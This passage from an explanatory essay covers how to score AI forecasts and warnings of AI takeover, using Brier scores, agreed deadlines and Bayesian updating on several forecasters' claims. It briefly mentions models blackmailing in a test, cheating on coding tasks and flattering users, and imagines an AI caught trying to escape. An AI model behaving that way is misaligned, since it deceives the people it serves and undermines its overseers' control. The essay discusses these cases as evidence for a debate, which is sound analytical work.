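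If Legg meant minimal AGI by "human level" in 2009, his forecast of 2028 is unchanged and still on course. If he meant full AGI, the forecast is several years late, because he now expects full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, assuming minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Many forecasters have made the opposite mistake. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction). The institute's 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year.

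Its summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
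| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters can make the timing defense too. One who expected the gold medal in the 2030s might say she was right about the event and wrong only about the date. Her event has happened, unlike the one in the radiology forecast, so anyone can measure how far off she was.

Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the four results do not show that the experts were better forecasters in general. Anyone who gives high probabilities to everything will score well on a list of events that happened. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.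 The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18, so "early" often described their forecasts accurately.

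### Scoring over several deadlines

A scoring rule can give a forecaster credit for a near miss without letting her decide how much she deserves. One such rule uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

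For a forecast of when something will arrive, we can score the probability for each of several deadlines and add the results. Suppose forecaster A gives 80%, 90% and 95% to arrival by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, while B gives 30%, 40% and 50%. If the event comes in 2028, the scores are:

| Deadline | Had the event happened? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| End of 2028 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
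| End of 2029 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A loses badly on the first deadline but wins narrowly over all three, because B kept doubting an event that came soon after that deadline. A loses overall if the event comes much later. If it comes in 2029, A's total is 1.45 and B's is 0.50, and if it hasn't come by the end of 2029, A's total rises to 2.35 while B's stays at 0.50.

The forecasters must also agree on the deadlines in advance. If only the first two deadlines counted, B would win by 0.45 to 0.65, so someone who chose the deadlines after the event could decide who wins.

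Until the event happens, we can score only the deadlines that have passed. On January 1, 2028, A would be behind 0.64 to 0.09 and could still win. If 2028 also passed without the event, she would trail 1.45 to 0.25, too far behind to catch up on the last deadline.

A's original forecast also determines what she can fairly say on that January morning. She gave a 20% chance to dates after 2027, half of it to 2028. Unless she has new evidence, "not yet" should therefore mean a 50% chance in the coming year. If she still says 90%, that is a new forecast, which should get its own score without replacing the old one.

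This method is almost useless for judging medians, because a forecaster who gives a 50% chance by a certain date scores 0.25 whether or not the event has happened by then. Of the three probabilities Legg gave in 2011, the 10% for 2018 scored 0.01, and the 50% for 2028 will score 0.25 whatever happens. Brendan Halstead, who worked on the *AI 2027* revisions, gave more useful probabilities in August 2026. He put the chance that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He will score 0.20 in total if that comes true by the first date, 0.40 if it comes true between the two, and 1.00 if it hasn't come true by the second.

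The shorter-term predictions in *AI 2027* offer some evidence before 2035. But accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100, so it did little to show whose long-run views to trust.

### Defining the event in advance

A dated forecast can't be scored if the forecasters disagree about whether the event has happened. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

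If A and B had been forecasting "AGI", the definition would decide which of them scored better. A judge who agreed with Huang would give A a total of 0.05 and B 1.10. A judge whose standard no system met by the end of 2029 would give A 2.35 and B 0.50. Legg anticipated part of this problem in 2009, when he predicted that skeptics would deny AGI's arrival when it happened, but unless both sides accept a test beforehand, he could say that about any date.

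A forecast that names a benchmark may also need to specify the test setup. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in the testers' standard setup. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast that AI would reach 90% by the end of 2026 would be right or wrong depending on which setup it specified.

Definitions can also shift when forecasters improve their methods. In 2025 Lifland and his colleagues forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They now forecast an "automated coder", which Lifland describes as a similar but somewhat easier milestone. A fair grader would judge the 2025 forecasts by the older, harder standard.

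The 2022 tournament avoided the problem on one question by naming a judge. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. His opinion may differ from a forecaster's own idea of AGI, but forecasters won't be able to change the definition after the date has passed.

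## Warnings of AI catastrophe: what a passed date shows

Some warnings about AI include a date. Others are only about what will follow if somebody builds a certain kind of machine, or are repeated at each new step because that step may go too far. A year without a catastrophe counts much more strongly against some of these warnings than against others.

### A "high risk" within three years

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he opened the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a world in which AI systems are in charge and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

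Christiano said it was hard to say what "high" meant, but he has given several numbers. The table combines the numbers in Wells' report with others from *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
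| AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed ahead | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow | Maybe 1/3 |
| Misaligned AI ends normal life for the listener, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None stated | Maybe 20% |

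These are easy to mix up. Wilkins applies the coin flip to "the next year or so", so anyone who scored Christiano from that article would mark him wrong two years too early. The coin flip also assumes that governments don't slow AI down. If they do, it will remain untested. For that case, Christiano gave no three-year figure and said only that the risk would remain "exceptionally high".

Suppose an observer thinks Christiano's view and a skeptic's are equally likely to be right, and the skeptic gives takeover practically no chance. Under the updating rule from the Quebec case, one quiet year in which Christiano's view gave takeover a 10% chance lowers the observer's confidence in that view from 50% to 47%. Three quiet years at full speed lower it to 33%. So we will learn very little about takeover by November 2027, and a good deal more by November 2029.

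Christiano's view on superintelligence can be tested earlier. If AI development doesn't slow and no AI is much better than people at almost everything by November 2027, the probability of his view should fall to 40% when weighed against the view of a skeptic who had ruled out such an AI by then.

He also said in advance that much of the three-year risk comes later in the period, so he could fairly say "not yet" in 2027 if he also lowered his estimate. If his full-speed estimate for the first year were 15%, for example, a year without a catastrophe should lower his estimate for November 2029 from 50% to 35/85, or 41%. After November 2029, he would need a new forecast.

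So far, his estimates have risen. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline, and warned that his figures varied from day to day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

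### Yudkowsky and Soares on the outcome and the date

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, forecasts that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. The book gives no date. An online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, distinguishes "easy calls" from "hard calls" and counts the date as a hard one. It gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said then that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

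No number of years without a catastrophe can refute this forecast. Only a superintelligence that left people alive could, and nobody has built one yet. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that humanity should react soon, and that advice depends partly on when the danger comes.

They support their refusal with the record of Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts. Its users expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. This 16-year shift in two years is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that such AI is far away, but it doesn't justify giving no probabilities. A forecaster who can't name the year can spread her probability over many years, as Legg did in 2009 and as the philosopher Toby Ord recommends in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

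The comparison with Szilard also has a weakness. Szilard couldn't predict when an atomic bomb would be built, but physicists could check his reasoning long before one existed. In 1939 they measured the neutrons that uranium gives off when it splits, and in December 1942 the first reactor ran in Chicago.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes no testable predictions about the systems that would come before a hostile superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that nobody can produce such a superintelligence as evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily companies would make today's language models friendly, and then said that their theory had always allowed for it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer, since their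 company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. They say it fits a theory that training gives AI "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, which a model could have learned from human writing. These examples would be more useful for settling the disagreement if either side had said beforehand how often such behavior should occur.

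Defenders of the pessimists reply that whether a theory is testable depends on which rival it is compared with. The pessimists made a risky prediction when others thought general AI impossible in our lifetimes, and it has held up well. But they predict much the same events, until near the end, as an optimist who also expected powerful general AI but thinks it will stay harmless, and the optimist's theory is then just as hard to test. This is a fair point about logic, but it can't support near certainty, because passing the same tests doesn't make either theory more likely relative to the other.

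### The doctor who warns at every dose

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends people who warn too early. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient now decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

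The doctor said only that any given dose might kill, so a few safe doses are weak evidence against the warning. Alexander calculates how weak such evidence is using another example, the fear that Russia would answer a new Western weapon in Ukraine with a tactical nuclear strike. On one theory, each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a strike, and on the other it has none. If both theories start out equally likely, then after three weapons and no strike the probability of the first is 0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1), or 48.5%. It would take about 34 weapons without a strike to lower that to one in three.

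By contrast, if a warner gives a 90% chance of catastrophe at each step, confidence in her theory should fall from 50% to 0.1% after three safe steps. How much trust a repeated warning should lose therefore depends on a probability that many warners never state, since "this might be the one" could mean 2% or 90%.

Alexander also limits the argument to dangers that grow. A higher dose is more likely to be toxic, and an older politician is more likely to have dementia. But someone who says before every election that the winners will abolish democracy has no reason to think the chance rises each time. If she has been wrong before, her listeners should go back to the low probability they would have assigned without her warnings.

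A growing danger makes repeated warnings more reasonable, but it also makes each false alarm stronger evidence against the warner. Suppose the risk under the cautious theory is 2% at the first step and doubles each time, to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, while the risk under the rival theory stays at zero. Five safe steps then lower the probability of the cautious theory from 50% to 33%, about as much as 34 safe steps would if the risk stayed at 2%. But the risk at the next step under the cautious theory is 64%, so an observer should now see a 21% risk in that step, compared with 1% at the start, even though she trusts the warner less.

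### Whether the danger from AI grows

Alexander applies his argument to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. Its critics said that safety advocates had worried about models built with 10²³ computing operations, then 10²⁴, and now 10²⁵, and had been wrong each time. Alexander thinks AI fits the same pattern as the drug, because he would be surprised if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists.

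That is a strong case that AI's power to do harm will grow. But a takeover also requires AI to use its power against people's wishes, and Barnett and colleagues argue that this has become less likely. They say OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched for problems and fixed the ones it found. They expect this to continue through a long middle period in which AI, like a company such as Microsoft, would be hard to switch off but unable to conquer the world. If models become more obedient as they grow more capable, the total danger could fall even as their power increases.

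Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can practice only on AI too weak to win a fight, and that the engineers' methods must then work the first time on AI that could win. A weaker system's obedience is little evidence that the stronger one would obey. Christiano is less certain than they are, but he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano also said in Toronto that the previous three to six months looked roughly like what one might see "shortly before something really bad would happen".

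AI therefore meets Alexander's condition for some dangers but may not for others. Its growing power is enough to justify testing each new model, as SB 1047 proposed. But the chance of takeover rises only if control fails to keep up with that power. A run of harmless models is some evidence that control will keep up, unless the harmlessness of weak systems is no guide to how stronger ones will behave.

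### A record that can hold only misses

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to score it. Anyone who can read the record of such forecasts will therefore find that they have always been wrong, whether the forecasters were cranks or careful judges.

Scoring rules have the same flaw. If one person gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance and another gives 0.12%, anyone alive to calculate their Brier scores will give the first 0.04 and the second almost 0. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should always answer zero.

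Survival can still be evidence against a forecast that gave extinction by 2029 a high probability, because such a forecast made reaching 2030 improbable. Some philosophers object that no one could have observed the alternative. If we do count survival as evidence, we should use the updating rule, because in a simple tally of misses a 90% forecast counts the same as a 2% forecast.

The problem applies only partly to Christiano's warning, because an AI takeover need not kill everyone. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. If a takeover happened, some of the people who heard him in Toronto might therefore survive and know that he had been right.

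### Warnings that prevent the event

Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. He told Patel's listeners that this could take six to 12 months. If the developers agree and no AI takeover follows, he could say that the pause worked, and a skeptic could say that there was never anything to prevent.

Forecasters can keep this from becoming an all-purpose excuse by giving two probabilities beforehand, one assuming people take precautions and one assuming they don't. Christiano did roughly this in 2023. He put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% with the precautions he expected, and at about 50% with no effort to avoid it. Suppose those figures applied to a fixed period, and a skeptic gave 1% in both cases. If the period passed without a takeover, an observer who had given each view a 50%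 chance of being right should lower her probability for Christiano's view to 46% if people had taken precautions, and to 34% if they had taken none.

A warner whose advice people followed thus loses little credibility when the date passes, but she gains none, since the skeptic also expected no catastrophe. To gain credibility, she needs evidence of what the precautions stopped, such as an AI system that investigators caught trying to escape. Both sides must also agree on what counts as a precaution. Christiano admitted that "no effort" was hard to define, and reports of his latest warning differ. According to Wells, he assumes development at the fastest possible pace, whereas EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the condition as AI labs failing to take proactive steps. These conditions are different because a lab could take a few such steps and hardly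 slow down.

### Nearer questions on which the sides disagree

People who disagree about catastrophe can look for earlier events that they expect to differ on, instead of waiting for 2100. Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues tried this with 22 forecasters and AI experts in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together, the two groups searched for questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

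Neither group moved far toward the other, and the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Five years without a catastrophe would also change little. If the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, an undecided observer's confidence in that group's view would fall by less than half a percentage point.

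The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The concerned group's figure was a third higher than the skeptics', compared with more than 160 times as high for the period to 2100. The broader question explains part of this narrowing, but much of the dispute seems to be about when AI will do serious harm, and less about whether it ever will.

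A skeptic who also expects trouble from AI eventually can't treat an uneventful 2030 as proof that AI is harmless, and a concerned forecaster can't treat a disaster in 2500 as support for her estimate of the risk this century.

### Dates dropped by advocates and by a skeptic

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post that urges readers not to defer to Yudkowsky too much, cites his 1999 view that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest and would probably cause human extinction. He was about 20 at the time, so the failed forecast is weak evidence about his judgment today. His refusal to name dates afterward may show that he learned from it, but it also means his later warnings can't be tested the same way. He has since acknowledged that his behavior suggests a median for AGI well before 2050, which is at least a rough date.

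Alexander has been more exact about his own expectations in *My AI Opinions*, where he estimates how long AI will take to go from handling 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly outdoing the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, a 50% chance of less than four and a 75% chance of less than ten. Once both sides agree that AI has passed the first milestone, they can score his forecast at each of those deadlines.

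Skeptics of AI progress should meet the same standard. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In November 2024, after reports that larger language models were bringing smaller gains, he wrote that events had vindicated the essay, not that it had been early. But the essay gave no date for a slowdown and no level of ability at which it would happen, so a slowdown in 2024 could count as confirmation as easily as one in 2022. Marcus can also say that he meant only gains from making models larger, and that companies have since changed their methods. That distinction is fair, but it means his essay predicted little about how far AI would get.

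Marcus has also made a forecast that can fail. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed on a list of ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.
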